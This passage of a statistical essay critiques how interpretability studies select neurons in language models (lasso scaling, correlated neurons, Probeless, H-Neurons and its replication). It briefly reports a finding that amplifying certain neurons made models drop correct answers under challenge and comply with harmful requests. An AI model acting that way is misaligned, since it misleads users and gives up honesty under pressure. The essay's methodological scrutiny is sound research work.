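The simulations by Freijeiro-González and colleagues have the advantage that the relevant inputs are known. They generated 100 inputs, made 10 of them relevant in the tests with unequal scales, and fitted the lasso to raw and standardized data 500 times per setting. In the hardest test with independent inputs, the relevant ones had variances from 0.5 to 25, and 12 irrelevant ones had variances from 0.5 to 50. On raw data, the lasso tended to pick the inputs with the largest scales, whether or not they were relevant, and standardization partly corrected this.

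But raw data often did no worse overall. Standardizing usually led to selecting more irrelevant inputs and about as many relevant ones. With 50 observations in the test just described, the residual error on the training data was 6.1 for raw inputs and 2.4 for standardized inputs, while the true noise variance was 13.7. Both models had therefore fit noise, the standardized one more so. When inputs were strongly correlated and only the relevant ones differed in scale, standardizing at that sample size led to selecting no more of the relevant inputs, and sometimes fewer.

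Freijeiro-González and colleagues conclude that standardizing inputs one at a time can disrupt the dependence between them. This conclusion needs care, because rescaling changes the inputs' covariances but not their correlations. Their design suggests another reason standardizing could hurt selection. All relevant inputs had the same coefficient in raw units, so those with larger variances had more influence on the target. In the tests with independent inputs, the four relevant inputs with the largest variances produced 89% of the signal's variance, so scale was a good guide to importance. They expect raw data to fail, and standardization to help, when only irrelevant inputs have large scales, and neuron A is close to that case.

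One of their real datasets contains 14 measures of 239 men. The target is body fat, which a formula computes from body density alone, so the correct input is known. Density has a tiny scale, since body fat falls from 45% to zero as density rises from 1.0 to 1.1. After standardization, two of the three lasso variants selected only density. Without standardization, all three selected at least three inputs. The unstandardized data had already been transformed to reduce skewness, but the inputs still had very different scales.

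### Correlated neurons

Correlation between neurons can also make a list of selected neurons misleading, even after standardization removes differences in scale. Freijeiro-González and colleagues credit Zou and Hastie (2005) with showing that the lasso tends to pick some inputs at random from a highly correlated group and drop the rest.

Suppose two neurons always have identical activations. The loss depends only on the sum of their weights, w₁ + w₂, and the L1 penalty on two nonnegative weights is λ(w₁ + w₂). Every nonnegative split of a given total therefore gives the same loss plus penalty, even if one neuron gets all the weight, so the split the probe learns depends on details of the solver.

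Real neurons are rarely exact copies of each other, so small differences in the data determine which one the probe selects. For example, two standardized neurons might have a correlation of 0.95 and thresholds of 0.35 and 0.34. The stronger neuron enters at λ = 0.35 and explains most of what the weaker one could add, so the weaker one enters only when λ falls to 0.15. If the weaker neuron's threshold were 0.33, it would enter only when λ was almost zero, and with a negative weight. With 400 examples, the standard error of the difference between the two thresholds is about 0.008. A difference of 0.01 could therefore easily reverse in another sample of texts, and the probe would then select the other neuron.

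On raw activations, the choice between correlated neurons is less arbitrary. Suppose one neuron's activation is always c times the other's, with c above 1. One unit of weight on the larger neuron has the same effect as c units on the smaller one, so putting all the weight on the larger neuron gives the same predictions with the smallest L1 penalty. Even at c = 1.1, an L1 penalty drops the smaller neuron completely, whereas an L2 penalty would split the contributions of the smaller and larger neurons in the ratio 1 : 1.21.

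In simulations by Freijeiro-González and colleagues, the lasso on raw data had trouble finding relevant inputs with small scales and instead picked correlated inputs with larger scales. A high-variance neuron in a sparse probe may therefore have been selected in place of smaller-scale neurons that carry the same information. Standardization removes the advantage of larger scale, but the choice among these neurons then becomes nearly arbitrary.

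### The elastic net

Zou and Hastie proposed the elastic net as a remedy for arbitrary selection. It uses both penalties at once, λ₁ times the sum of absolute weights plus λ₂/2 times the sum of squared weights. For a single neuron, the solution that Larsson and Wallin give for uncorrelated inputs becomes, in the notation used here,

w = sign(cov(h, y)) · max(|cov(h, y)| − λ₁, 0) / (v + λ₂).

In an elastic net, the L1 penalty determines whether a neuron enters the probe, and the L2 penalty then shrinks its weight. For two identical neurons, the L2 penalty is smallest when the weight is split equally between them, so both enter together. The probe therefore selects a group of interchangeable neurons where the lasso would select only one.

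The elastic net also depends on similar scales, so researchers who want it to show whole groups need to put the neurons on a common scale first. Its entry threshold is the same as the lasso's, so on raw activations the neuron with the largest mean gap still enters first. If one neuron is c times another, the smaller one joins only when λ₂S is greater than c(c − 1)λ₁, where S = w₁ + c·w₂ is their combined weight in the smaller neuron's units. When the neurons are identical (c = 1), both always join. When c = 10, λ₂S has to be more than 90 times λ₁, so the smaller copy usually stays out.

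### Bootstrap stability

A researcher can use the bootstrap to check how much a selection depends on the particular training examples. They draw a new training set of the same size from the original examples, with replacement, and refit the probe. After several rounds, they compare the selected sets, often by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of ten neurons that share six have a similarity of 6/14, or 0.43.

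A related method, stability selection, keeps only the inputs that the lasso picks in a large share of such refits. Freijeiro-González and colleagues cite an analysis of 4,088 bacterial genes in 71 samples, in which stability selection kept three.

Low stability is a sign of correlated neurons or too little data. High stability does not rule out an artifact of scale, because the neurons' scales barely change between resamples. In the example with 400 texts, neuron A has the largest estimated mean gap in about 99% of samples, so a one-neuron probe on raw activations would be almost perfectly stable but only 56% accurate.

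### The claim about hallucination neurons

These problems matter for *H-Neurons*, in which Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that fewer than one in a thousand MLP neurons are enough to predict whether a language model's answer is a hallucination (a plausible but false statement). For each of six models, they sampled ten answers to each question from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that contained the factual answer.

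Their probe used each neuron's contribution to the residual stream instead of its raw activation, because a neuron with a large activation can have little effect if its output weights are small. To measure the contribution, they divided the length of the vector that the neuron adds to its layer's output by the length of the layer's whole output. They call this measure CETT. It can be thought of as the neuron's share of the output, although the shares do not add up to one. They averaged CETT separately over the answer tokens and over the other tokens of each response.

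They then trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. The positive class was wrong answers, and the negative class was correct answers plus the remaining tokens of all responses, so that the probe would not pick neurons that are active in all answers or all text. They chose the penalty strength to maximize the sum of the probe's held-out accuracy and the model's own accuracy with the selected neurons switched off. They called the neurons with positive weights "H-neurons".

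In Gemma-3-4B, an L1 penalty selected 0.10 per thousand neurons, or about 35. A probe on these neurons was right about 76.9% of answers on TriviaQA, compared with 62.0% for a probe on the same number of random neurons. On biomedical questions from BioASQ, the figures were 71.0% and 56.0%. The selected neurons did better than random ones for all six models on the three datasets of real questions. On questions about invented things, however, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B was right only 43.1% of the time, compared with 50.6% for random neurons.

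Gao and colleagues also multiplied the selected neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more willing to accept false premises, follow misleading context, give up correct answers when challenged and comply with harmful requests. They concluded that the neurons represent a general tendency to comply.

### The replication

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, but labelled answers somewhat differently. Each model has 348,160 MLP neurons. On Gemma, the L1 probe kept 9 for TriviaQA, 8 for BioASQ and 4 for NQ-Open, a set of questions from web searches. The AUROC was 0.811, 0.974 and 0.628, respectively. AUROC is the probability that a random hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a random correct one, so guessing gives 0.5.

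They describe these results as exceeding the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but the two sets of figures are not comparable. Theirs are AUROC minus 0.5, while the original figures are the difference in accuracy from a probe on random neurons. They also attribute the original figures to a different model family, although those figures match Gao and colleagues' results for Gemma-3-4B. The replication does support the claim that a few neurons can predict hallucinations well on two of the three datasets.

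Cavus and colleagues then asked whether only the selected neurons could do so. For TriviaQA they used a second run, which selected 10 neurons, so they examined 22 in total across the three datasets.

| Dataset | Neurons | Correlation above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Mean bootstrap Jaccard | Also among the top neurons of an L2 probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
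| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 neurons, 19 had a close substitute that the probe left out. Chance is unlikely to explain such high correlations, because with 1,000 examples and roughly normal data, the largest of 348,160 chance correlations would be only about 0.16. Some of the correlation may come from the measure itself, since the outputs of all neurons in a layer are divided by the same number at each token.

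If the selected sets stay the same size, the Jaccard values correspond to two resamples sharing about 6 of 10 neurons for TriviaQA, 6 or 7 of 8 for BioASQ and 2 or 3 of 4 for NQ-Open. These values are averages over only five resamples. For the last column, Cavus and colleagues trained a probe with an L2 penalty, ranked its neurons by absolute weight and kept the same number of top neurons as the L1 probe had selected. The L1 and L2 selections shared one neuron for TriviaQA, two for BioASQ and none for NQ-Open.

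The probes worked across datasets even when their neurons differed. The neurons selected for NQ-Open and BioASQ did not overlap, but the NQ-Open probe reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ. This suggests that many neurons carry the signal and that each fit selects a few of them. Cavus and colleagues conclude that L1 selection picks representatives from groups of correlated neurons. They accept that the selected neurons predict hallucinations, but not that hallucination is located specifically in those neurons.

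Their evidence on causation is weaker than they suggest. Switching off the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Their significance test compared the selected neurons with no intervention, not with the random neurons. The drop is also surprising, since switching off neurons that cause hallucinations should not make a model less accurate.

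### Scale as a rival explanation

Neither Gao and colleagues nor Cavus and colleagues describe standardizing the features before training their probes. Output shares make layers easier to compare because each share is relative to its own layer's output. But within a layer, a neuron that writes large vectors has a larger share than one that writes small vectors, and usually a larger mean gap in absolute terms.

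Cavus and colleagues used C = 1. Under the entry rule, with 2,000 examples in two equal classes, the first neuron would need a mean gap of at least 4/2,000, or 0.002. If all 10,240 neurons in a layer wrote equally large vectors in unrelated directions, each would have an output share of about 0.01. A neuron of this size could enter only if its mean share differed by at least 20% between the classes. For a neuron with a share of 0.2, a difference of 1% would be enough. We would therefore expect a very short list if most neurons are too small to pass the threshold, however reliably they respond to hallucinations.

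Scale could also produce the disagreement between the L1 and L2 lists. The neurons in the example are independent within each class, so there are no groups of substitutes. On raw activations, the L1 probe selects A first. An L2 probe with a very weak penalty gives D the largest absolute weight, because D's activations are so small that it needs a large weight to have any effect. With a somewhat stronger penalty, the L2 probe gives B the largest weight. In both cases, the overlap between the two probes' top neurons is 0%. After standardization, both probes rank the neurons B, C, A, D at every penalty strength, and the overlap is 100%.

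The same argument applies to the neurons that recurred. The lists for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, and Cavus and colleagues calculated that the probability of this under random selection was about 2 in 10¹⁷. Their calculation assumes that all 348,160 neurons were equally likely to be selected. If only 20 neurons had output shares large enough to be selected easily, random lists of 10 and 8 from those 20 would share four on average. Some of the recurring neurons could therefore have large output shares but no special role in hallucination.

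An intervention that multiplies a neuron's activation by a fixed factor changes the layer's output in proportion to the neuron's output share. If the selected neurons have larger output shares than average, the same factor disturbs the model more than it does with random neurons from the same layers. A fair control would use random neurons with similar output shares.

*NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on size. It ranks MLP neurons in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by a raw mean gap in their output just before the model starts its answer. Probes on the top several thousand neurons had AUROCs of 0.738 to 0.825. Probes on the same number of random neurons did slightly better in all three models, with AUROCs of 0.753 to 0.829. Selection helped mainly with very small sets, most clearly on TriviaQA, where the top neurons beat random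 ones from the same layers at every set size tested from 4 to 256.

They also tested neurons with above-average variance and below-average mean gaps, which reached only 0.568 to 0.600, so high variance alone is not enough to predict hallucinations. But neurons with a small gap and a large variance have a small effect size and should do badly in any case. The control does not show whether the top-ranked neurons have large gaps because of their effect sizes or their scales.

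Correlation probably explains at least part of the replication's findings. It accounts for the close substitutes and predicts the unstable selections, whereas differences in scale would tend to make a selection more stable, given enough data. Scale could still be a second cause of the low overlap between the L1 and L2 lists, but this hasn't been tested. An easy test would be to standardize the output shares on the training data, fit both probes again and compare their lists. If the overlap rose well above 25%, scale was an important cause of the disagreement. If it stayed low, correlation would be the better explanation.

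## Ranking neurons by weight size and by class statistics

Many studies rank all the neurons in a layer by the absolute value of their weights in a trained probe, or by a statistic that needs no probe, such as the mean gap. The mean gap favours high-variance neurons, but raw weights can have the opposite bias and rank a neuron first because it hardly varies.

### Raw weight and contribution

With plenty of data and no penalty, a probe on the four example neurons ranks them by Fisher's weights Δ/σ², which are 10 for D, 4 for B, 1 for C and 0.015 for A. D comes first even though it is only 52% accurate on its own.

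Since Δ = dσ, where d is the effect size, Fisher's weight equals d/σ. If two neurons have the same effect size but one has a tenth of the other's scale, the smaller-scale neuron gets a weight ten times larger. A neuron's contribution is its weight times its standard deviation, so this factor cancels. With these weights, the contributions are 2.83 for B, 1.12 for C, 0.30 for A and 0.10 for D, which ranks the neurons in the same order as their effect sizes.

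An L2 penalty of strength λ makes a neuron's weight proportional to dσ/(σ² + λ), where d is the effect size and σ is the neuron's standard deviation. This is close to d/σ when σ² is far above λ, and close to dσ/λ when σ² is far below it. For a given effect size, the weight is largest when σ = √λ. Ranking neurons by raw weight therefore favours low-variance neurons when the penalty is weak and high-variance neurons when it is strong.

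| λ | Order by raw weight | Order by contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | D, B, C, A | B, C, A, D |
| 0.004 | B, C, D, A | B, C, A, D |
| 0.1 | B, C, A, D | B, C, A, D |
| 10 | B, C, A, D | A, C, B, D |
| 100 | A, B, C, D | A, C, B, D |

D comes first only when λ is below about 0.00015. Scikit-learn's default setting would make the penalty that weak only with about 27,000 or more examples.

At λ = 10, ranking by raw weight matches the order of the effect sizes, but ranking by contribution does not. The match is a coincidence, because A's weight is small only in raw units. The contributions describe this probe correctly, since its score depends mostly on A. Ranking by contribution therefore recovers the order of the effect sizes only if the penalty has not distorted the fit.

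Raw weights also depend on where in the network a researcher reads the activations. If a normalization layer shrank A by a factor of 250, as with the coordinate mentioned earlier, A's Fisher weight would rise from 0.015 to 3.75, almost as high as B's, but its contribution would still be 0.30.

Even without a penalty, a neuron can have a large contribution and carry no information about the concept by itself. Suppose two neurons have σ = 1 and a within-class correlation of 0.8, but only the first has a gap between its class means. Fisher's discriminant gives the second neuron a negative weight 80% as large as the first's, because subtracting it cancels noise that the two share. Checking a neuron's effect size as well as its contribution is therefore useful.

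### Which scores depend on scale

A simple test for any score is whether multiplying one neuron's activations by a constant can change that neuron's rank. With the raw mean gap, it can. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, proposed ranking neurons by this gap and called the method Probeless. For attributes with more than two values, such as grammatical case, Probeless adds up the absolute mean gaps between all pairs of values.

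*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) proposed a variant, MeanSelect, which divides the mean gap by the range of the neuron's activations on words with the concept. Gurnee and colleagues also tested the F-statistic, which compares the variance between classes with the variance within them. For two classes of equal size and n examples in total, the F-statistic is about nd²/4, where d is the effect size, so it ranks neurons by the magnitude of d.

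The table gives the scores of the four neurons. Scores that depend on the number of examples assume 100 per class. AUC is the AUROC when a neuron's activation alone is the classification score.

| Score | A | B | C | D | Changes if the neuron is rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap (Probeless) | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | yes |
| Weight without a penalty | 0.015 | 4 | 1 | 10 | yes |
| Contribution without a penalty | 0.30 | 2.83 | 1.12 | 0.10 | no |
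| F-statistic | 4.5 | 200 | 50 | 0.5 | no |
| MeanSelect | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.02 | no |
| AUC | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.53 | no |

The scale-free scores agree here because the neurons are normally distributed and independent, but they can disagree on real activations. MeanSelect depends on the two most extreme values, so a single massive activation can push a neuron far down the list. AUC depends only on the order of the activations, so a few enormous values have little effect on it. Mutual information is also scale-free, and it can detect a neuron whose spread differs between the classes while its mean stays the same, which the mean gap and the F-statistic would miss.

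Fan and colleagues take another score from Mu and Andreas (2020). It measures the overlap between the tokens on which a neuron's activation exceeds a threshold and the tokens that have the concept. The threshold is a percentile of the activations. If it is computed separately for each neuron, the score doesn't depend on the neuron's scale, but if all neurons share one threshold, high-variance neurons exceed it more often. Fan and colleagues warn that the method may select neurons that are above the threshold regardless of the concept, which could happen only with a shared threshold.

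### The Gaussian probe and elastic-net weights

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, rank neurons by how well they predict the attribute, not by their weights. They suspected that weight-based rankings are "sensitive to feature collinearity, variance and regularization". Their method first picks the neuron that best predicts the attribute, then repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves the prediction. Choosing 50 of BERT's 768 neurons this way with ordinary probes would require training about 38,400 probes. Instead, they fit one multivariate Gaussian distribution to all the neurons for each value of the attribute, and derive the distribution for any subset of neurons from it without further training.

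Their ranking does not depend on scale, even though their fit includes a prior. They set the prior's mean to the mean of the data and its covariance matrix to that of the data with the correlations removed. If we multiply a neuron by c, the prior and the fitted distribution stretch by the same factor, and c cancels when the probe compares the attribute's values. A prior that gave every neuron a variance of 1 would bring scale back in, because it would overwhelm the data for D and hardly affect A.

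In tests on 36 languages, about 35 coordinates of multilingual BERT were enough to encode most of the information about an attribute, compared with about 10 for the older fastText word vectors. The method's main weakness is that it assumes activations are Gaussian. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) found that the Gaussian probe can get worse as it receives more coordinates. More coordinates cannot reduce the true information, so the probe must get worse because it fits the data poorly. The method could therefore miss an informative neuron that has rare, enormous values.

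The most common weight-based ranking comes from Dalvi and colleagues (2019), who trained a linear probe with the elastic net and sorted neurons by absolute weight. This score depends on scale in two ways. The L1 penalty excludes neurons with small mean gaps, which favours neurons with high variance. Among the neurons that remain, those with lower variance get larger weights if the L2 penalty is weak. If a single neuron's scale varies while its effect size stays fixed, its lasso weight is largest when its covariance with the labels is twice λ, the strength of the L1 penalty. An elastic-net ranking therefore favours neurons of an intermediate scale that depends on the penalties.

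Standardizing the activations before training would make raw weights and contributions the same, but neither Antverg and Belinkov nor Fan and colleagues describe doing this for their elastic-net probes.

### Sampling noise

All these scores are estimated from a limited number of examples, and for some of them the error depends on the neuron's scale. The chance gaps that can make a lasso probe select an unrelated neuron first also affect Probeless. With 100 examples per class, an unrelated neuron with σ = 20 has an estimated gap larger than B's true gap about 72% of the time. If a layer had eight such neurons and their errors were independent, at least one would almost certainly rank above B. With 10,000 examples per class, a single such neuron would rank above B in only about one in 2,500 samples of that size.

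*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) uses Probeless to choose concept neurons, partly on the grounds that a method based on averages can handle noisy activations. Averaging reduces noise, but the remaining noise is proportional to each neuron's standard deviation. Because Probeless ranks neurons by the gap between their class averages, it tends to pick neurons whose gaps are large by chance.

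Ranking by raw weight has the reverse problem, because it can favor an unrelated neuron whose activations vary little. With 100 examples per class, Fisher's weight for an unrelated neuron with σ = 0.01 has a standard error of about 14, so the weight's magnitude exceeds B's weight of 4 about 78% of the time.

The estimated effect size of an unrelated neuron has a standard error of about 0.14 at this sample size, whatever the neuron's scale. Among 10,000 unrelated neurons, the largest estimate would typically be about 0.55. Neuron A, whose true effect size is 0.3, would not stand out from these neurons, but B and C would. Scale-free scores can therefore still produce false positives, but not mainly from neurons with extreme variances.

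### Separating the probe from the ranking

Before Antverg and Belinkov, researchers usually tested a ranking by taking the probe that had produced it and training that probe on the top neurons alone. High accuracy could then mean either that the ranking was good or only that the probe was good. Antverg and Belinkov separated these two explanations by testing every ranking with two classifiers, one linear and one Gaussian.

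They compared the elastic-net, Gaussian and Probeless rankings on the residual coordinates of M-BERT and XLM-R, multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa. The comparison covered 9 languages, 13 grammatical attributes such as tense and gender, and layers 2, 7 and 12, which gave 156 configurations for each model. They also included the reverse of each ranking and a random ranking.

In almost half of the configurations, as hoped, every ranking did better than random neurons, and random neurons did better than every reversed ranking. In the rest, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of neurons. The Gaussian classifier sometimes did better with random neurons, or even neurons from a reversed ranking, than the linear classifier did with its own top neurons. In other configurations the Gaussian classifier failed, occasionally scoring lower than always guessing the most common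 value would.

Some of the Gaussian classifier's success came from memorizing words. Antverg and Belinkov checked this by training the classifiers to predict a random label assigned to each word, then subtracting each classifier's accuracy on this control from its accuracy on the real task. The difference was larger for the linear classifier than for the Gaussian one when they used more than a certain number of neurons.

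With only a few neurons, the linear classifier did better using the Gaussian ranking than its own, but with more neurons its own ranking was better. Scale could explain the early advantage, since the largest raw weights may partly reflect it and the Gaussian ranking does not depend on it. But the Gaussian method also avoids neurons that repeat information from those already selected, which helps most in a short list. Comparing raw weights with contributions from the same linear probe would isolate the effect of scale, but Antverg and Belinkov did not do this.

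### Overlap across languages

Antverg and Belinkov also compared the top 100 neurons for the same attribute in different languages. In layer 7 of M-BERT, the Probeless lists for Spanish number and French number shared 70 neurons, where two random lists would share about 13. Probeless was the most consistent of the three rankings across languages, and the Gaussian ranking was rarely consistent at all. They suggest this inconsistency may be a weakness of the Gaussian ranking.

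Shared scale may also contribute to the consistency. A neuron with high variance in Spanish text probably has it in French text too, and high variance tends to produce a large mean gap for any attribute. No one appears to have tested how much of the overlap this explains.

A few outliers could not explain all of the overlap. If the same 20 high-variance neurons were on both lists and the other 80 places were filled at random, the lists would share about 29 neurons. Differences in scale among the remaining neurons would increase the overlap. However, if scales follow a log-normal distribution and effect sizes in the two languages are unrelated, a typical neuron's scale would have to differ from the median by a factor of about ten for the overlap to reach 70. Some of the agreement between Spanish and French therefore probably comes from real similarity in how the model represents number.

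Overlaps between different attributes can help show whether scale affects the rankings, because shared scale should raise these overlaps too. In M-BERT, some pairs of configurations overlapped less than chance would predict, which suggests that scale does not dominate its rankings. In XLM-R, every pair overlapped at least as much as chance would predict, and most overlapped more. Antverg and Belinkov take this to mean that some neurons in XLM-R encode several attributes. A few neurons with large variances would produce the same pattern, so scale is a more plausible alternative explanation for XLM-R than for M-BERT. Ranking the neurons again by effect size would distinguish the two explanations.

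### Interventions and the size of the edit

A classifier can read information from a neuron even when the model does not use that information. Antverg and Belinkov therefore edited the top neurons of each ranking and checked whether the model's predicted word changed. They aimed to change only the attribute. For tense, changing "makes" to "made" counts as a success, but changing it to "prepared" does not.

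In most configurations, zeroing up to about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, did not affect the output, and the three rankings did not differ clearly.

Their second method moves each selected neuron towards its mean for another value of the attribute. The step is the difference between the neuron's two means times a coefficient that falls from 8 for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the last. For Spanish gender in layer 2, moving the top 50 Probeless neurons changed 49% of predictions, and 37% of all predictions were successes as defined above. Setting the same number of neurons to zero changed 1% of predictions and produced no successes.

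They compared the success rates at the point where editing more neurons stopped helping. In M-BERT, Probeless had the highest rate in 19 of 24 tests and usually needed fewer neurons. Its advantage was smaller in XLM-R, where it ranked first in 11 tests, tied with the elastic net in 5 and ranked behind it in 8. In separate English, Spanish and French models, Probeless ranked first without a tie in 13 of 24 tests. They concluded that Probeless is better at finding neurons the models use.

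The size of the edits could also explain these results. Each neuron moves in proportion to its mean gap, and Probeless ranks the neurons with the largest gaps first, where they also get the largest coefficients. For an attribute with two values, no other ranking can move the activation vector further with the same number of neurons. If we edit only the top neuron in the example, Probeless moves A by 48, ranking by effect size moves B by 8, and ranking by unpenalized weight moves D by 0.008.

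Some of Antverg and Belinkov's other results fit this explanation. Raising the largest coefficient, which makes every edit bigger, increased both the success rate and the number of other errors. Probeless also had a higher success rate and more of these errors than the other rankings. In the ablation tests, where the edits did not depend on the mean gap, the rankings performed about equally, but those tests changed so few predictions that they could hardly have revealed a difference.

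Edit size cannot explain all of the results. For English tense, the elastic-net ranking did better than Probeless in every layer of M-BERT, XLM-R and the English model, even though its edits should have been no larger.

In *IDANI*, Antverg, Ben-David and Belinkov (2022) used the same kind of edit to help a fine-tuned BERT model with texts from an unfamiliar domain, such as film reviews for a model trained on airline reviews. When they edited 50 neurons with the largest coefficient fixed at 8, Probeless and the elastic net each raised the average score over 52 pairs of domains by 0.25 points. When they instead chose the best coefficient and number of neurons for each pair on the test data, the average gain was 1.77 points for Probeless and 0.93 for the elastic net, and Probeless did better in 47 of the pairs.

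This may not count against the edit-size explanation. Tuning lets the elastic net use larger coefficients to make up for its smaller gaps, but the largest coefficient tried was 10, which may not have been enough. Choosing the best result from many settings also favours a ranking whose results vary more between settings, as results from larger edits probably do. The tie at fixed settings is therefore easier to interpret than the tuned results, and it shows no advantage for Probeless.

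None of these experiments matched the size of the edits across rankings. A direct test would rescale each edit so that the activation vector moves the same distance whichever neurons are chosen. If Probeless still had the highest success rate, its advantage could not come from larger edits.

### Agreement between rankings

Fan and colleagues tried to judge rankings without a classifier or an intervention. They assumed that neurons chosen by several methods are more likely to be informative. They compared six methods on the residual coordinates of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, using concepts such as parts of speech. Each method's score measures how much its top 10, 30 or 50 neurons overlap with a combined list from the other methods. The table shows the scores for parts of speech, averaged here over layers 1, 6 and 12. It also includes MeanSelect, which they tested separately.

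| Ranking | BERT | RoBERTa | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Elastic net | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Lasso | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Ridge | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Activation threshold | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Gaussian | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| MeanSelect | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Probeless had the highest overall agreement. In one comparison on BERT, it shared 66% of its top neurons with the elastic net and 55% with the lasso. Fan and colleagues call it the most consistent method, but note that a group of similar methods could skew the vote.

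A shared dependence on scale could have this effect. Probeless ranks neurons by the gap between class means, and an L1 penalty on raw activations also admits them by that gap. MeanSelect differs from Probeless mainly in dividing the gap by the neuron's range, and this lowered the agreement by 14% in BERT and by about a third in the other two models. The Gaussian ranking, which is also scale-free, agreed least with the others. These differences are consistent with a consensus biased towards high-variance neurons, but they do not establish that bias, because the range is a noisy measure of scale and the Gaussian ranking has other weaknesses.

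The strength of the penalties also matters. Fan and colleagues set both to 0.01 and write the loss as a sum over all words. With hundreds of words or more, such penalties would have almost no effect, so the raw weights should favour low-variance neurons. If their code instead averages the loss, a neuron whose mean gap is below 0.04 could not enter an L1 probe on its own, and ridge weights would favour neurons with a standard deviation of roughly 0.3. High agreement with Probeless is easier to explain if the loss is averaged. Such agreement would also arise if most neurons had similar scales, because all the rankings would then tend to favour the same ones.

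The methods rank differently by accuracy. When Fan and colleagues trained an unpenalized classifier on each method's top 50 neurons in BERT, it was 97% accurate with the ridge neurons, 95% with lasso and 94% with Probeless. They argue that this test favours rankings that come from classifiers. The differences are also small, since even 50 random neurons reached 86%.

### Mean gaps in MLP neurons

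All of these comparisons used residual coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues compared rankings on MLP neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used activations from just after the nonlinearity. For each ranking, they trained a new probe on the top k neurons and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive examples it finds. The table shows average scores over the models and more than 100 concepts, with the best layer chosen for each combination.

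| Ranking | F1 at k = 1 | F1 at k = 8 | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.26 |
| Mean gap | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.30 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Weight in an L1 probe | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

Optimal sparse probing searches for the best set of k neurons jointly, but often reached its one-minute time limit. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that simple scores do about as well as sophisticated ones, and they recommend the mean gap when speed matters most.

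The L1 probe's largest weight was a slightly worse guide to the best single neuron than the mean gap. This may be because a raw weight also depends on the neuron's scale, or because correlated neurons split the weight between them. By k = 8 the L1 probe did better, probably because it fits the neurons' weights jointly, while ranking by mean gap may select eight neurons that carry the same information.

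The mean gap and the F-statistic gave the same score to three decimal places for every k from 1 to 8 except one, where they differed by 0.001. Because the F-statistic ranks by effect size, this agreement is the best available evidence that scale matters little when ranking MLP neurons of this kind. Scale may matter more in the residual stream, where a few coordinates can have far larger variances than the rest.

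However, the comparison left out neurons with small mean gaps. To save computing time, Gurnee and colleagues kept only the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean gaps in each layer before applying any of the methods, and only the top 50 for optimal sparse probing. The 1,024-neuron cutoff removed half of each layer in the smallest model and 94% in the largest. A neuron with σ = 0.01 and an effect size of 2 would be 84% accurate on its own, but its mean gap would be only 0.02. If the cutoff removed it, ranking by F-statistic or mutual information could not select it.

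## Difference-of-means directions

A difference-of-means direction is the vector of mean gaps Δ, with one entry per neuron. It requires only the two class averages, so there is nothing to train and no penalty to choose. It can also be computed when there are fewer examples than neurons, unlike Fisher's discriminant W⁻¹Δ, because the within-class covariance matrix W then has no inverse.

Researchers use the direction as a probe or as a steering vector. As a probe, it gives each text the score Δ₁h₁ + Δ₂h₂ + …. To steer the model's behaviour, they add αΔ to the residual stream while the model runs, where α sets the strength. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calls the difference of means a widely used estimator of steering directions.

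### Scale without a penalty

Rescaling a neuron changes its contribution to the difference-of-means direction, though not to an unpenalized probe. If we multiply the neuron's activations by ten, the gap between its class means also grows tenfold. That gap is the neuron's weight, so its contribution, which is weight times activation, grows a hundredfold. An L2 probe approaches the difference-of-means direction when the penalty is very strong.

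In the four-neuron example, the difference-of-means direction Δ is (6, 1, 1, 0.001), and its cosine with neuron A's axis is 0.97. The effect size along any direction w is wᵀΔ/√(wᵀWw). For w = Δ, the effect size is 38/√14,401, or 0.32, which gives an accuracy of 56%. Fisher's discriminant reaches 87% on the same neurons.

Dividing each neuron's activation h by its within-class standard deviation σ before taking the difference of means closes the accuracy gap, raising accuracy to 87.1%. Each neuron's difference in means Δ then becomes an effect size, Δ/σ. A weight of Δ/σ on h/σ is equivalent to a weight of Δ/σ² on h, which is Fisher's discriminant when the neurons are independent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states that the difference-of-means direction agrees with Fisher's discriminant without rescaling if both classes have the same spherical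 covariance matrix, meaning equal variances and no correlations.

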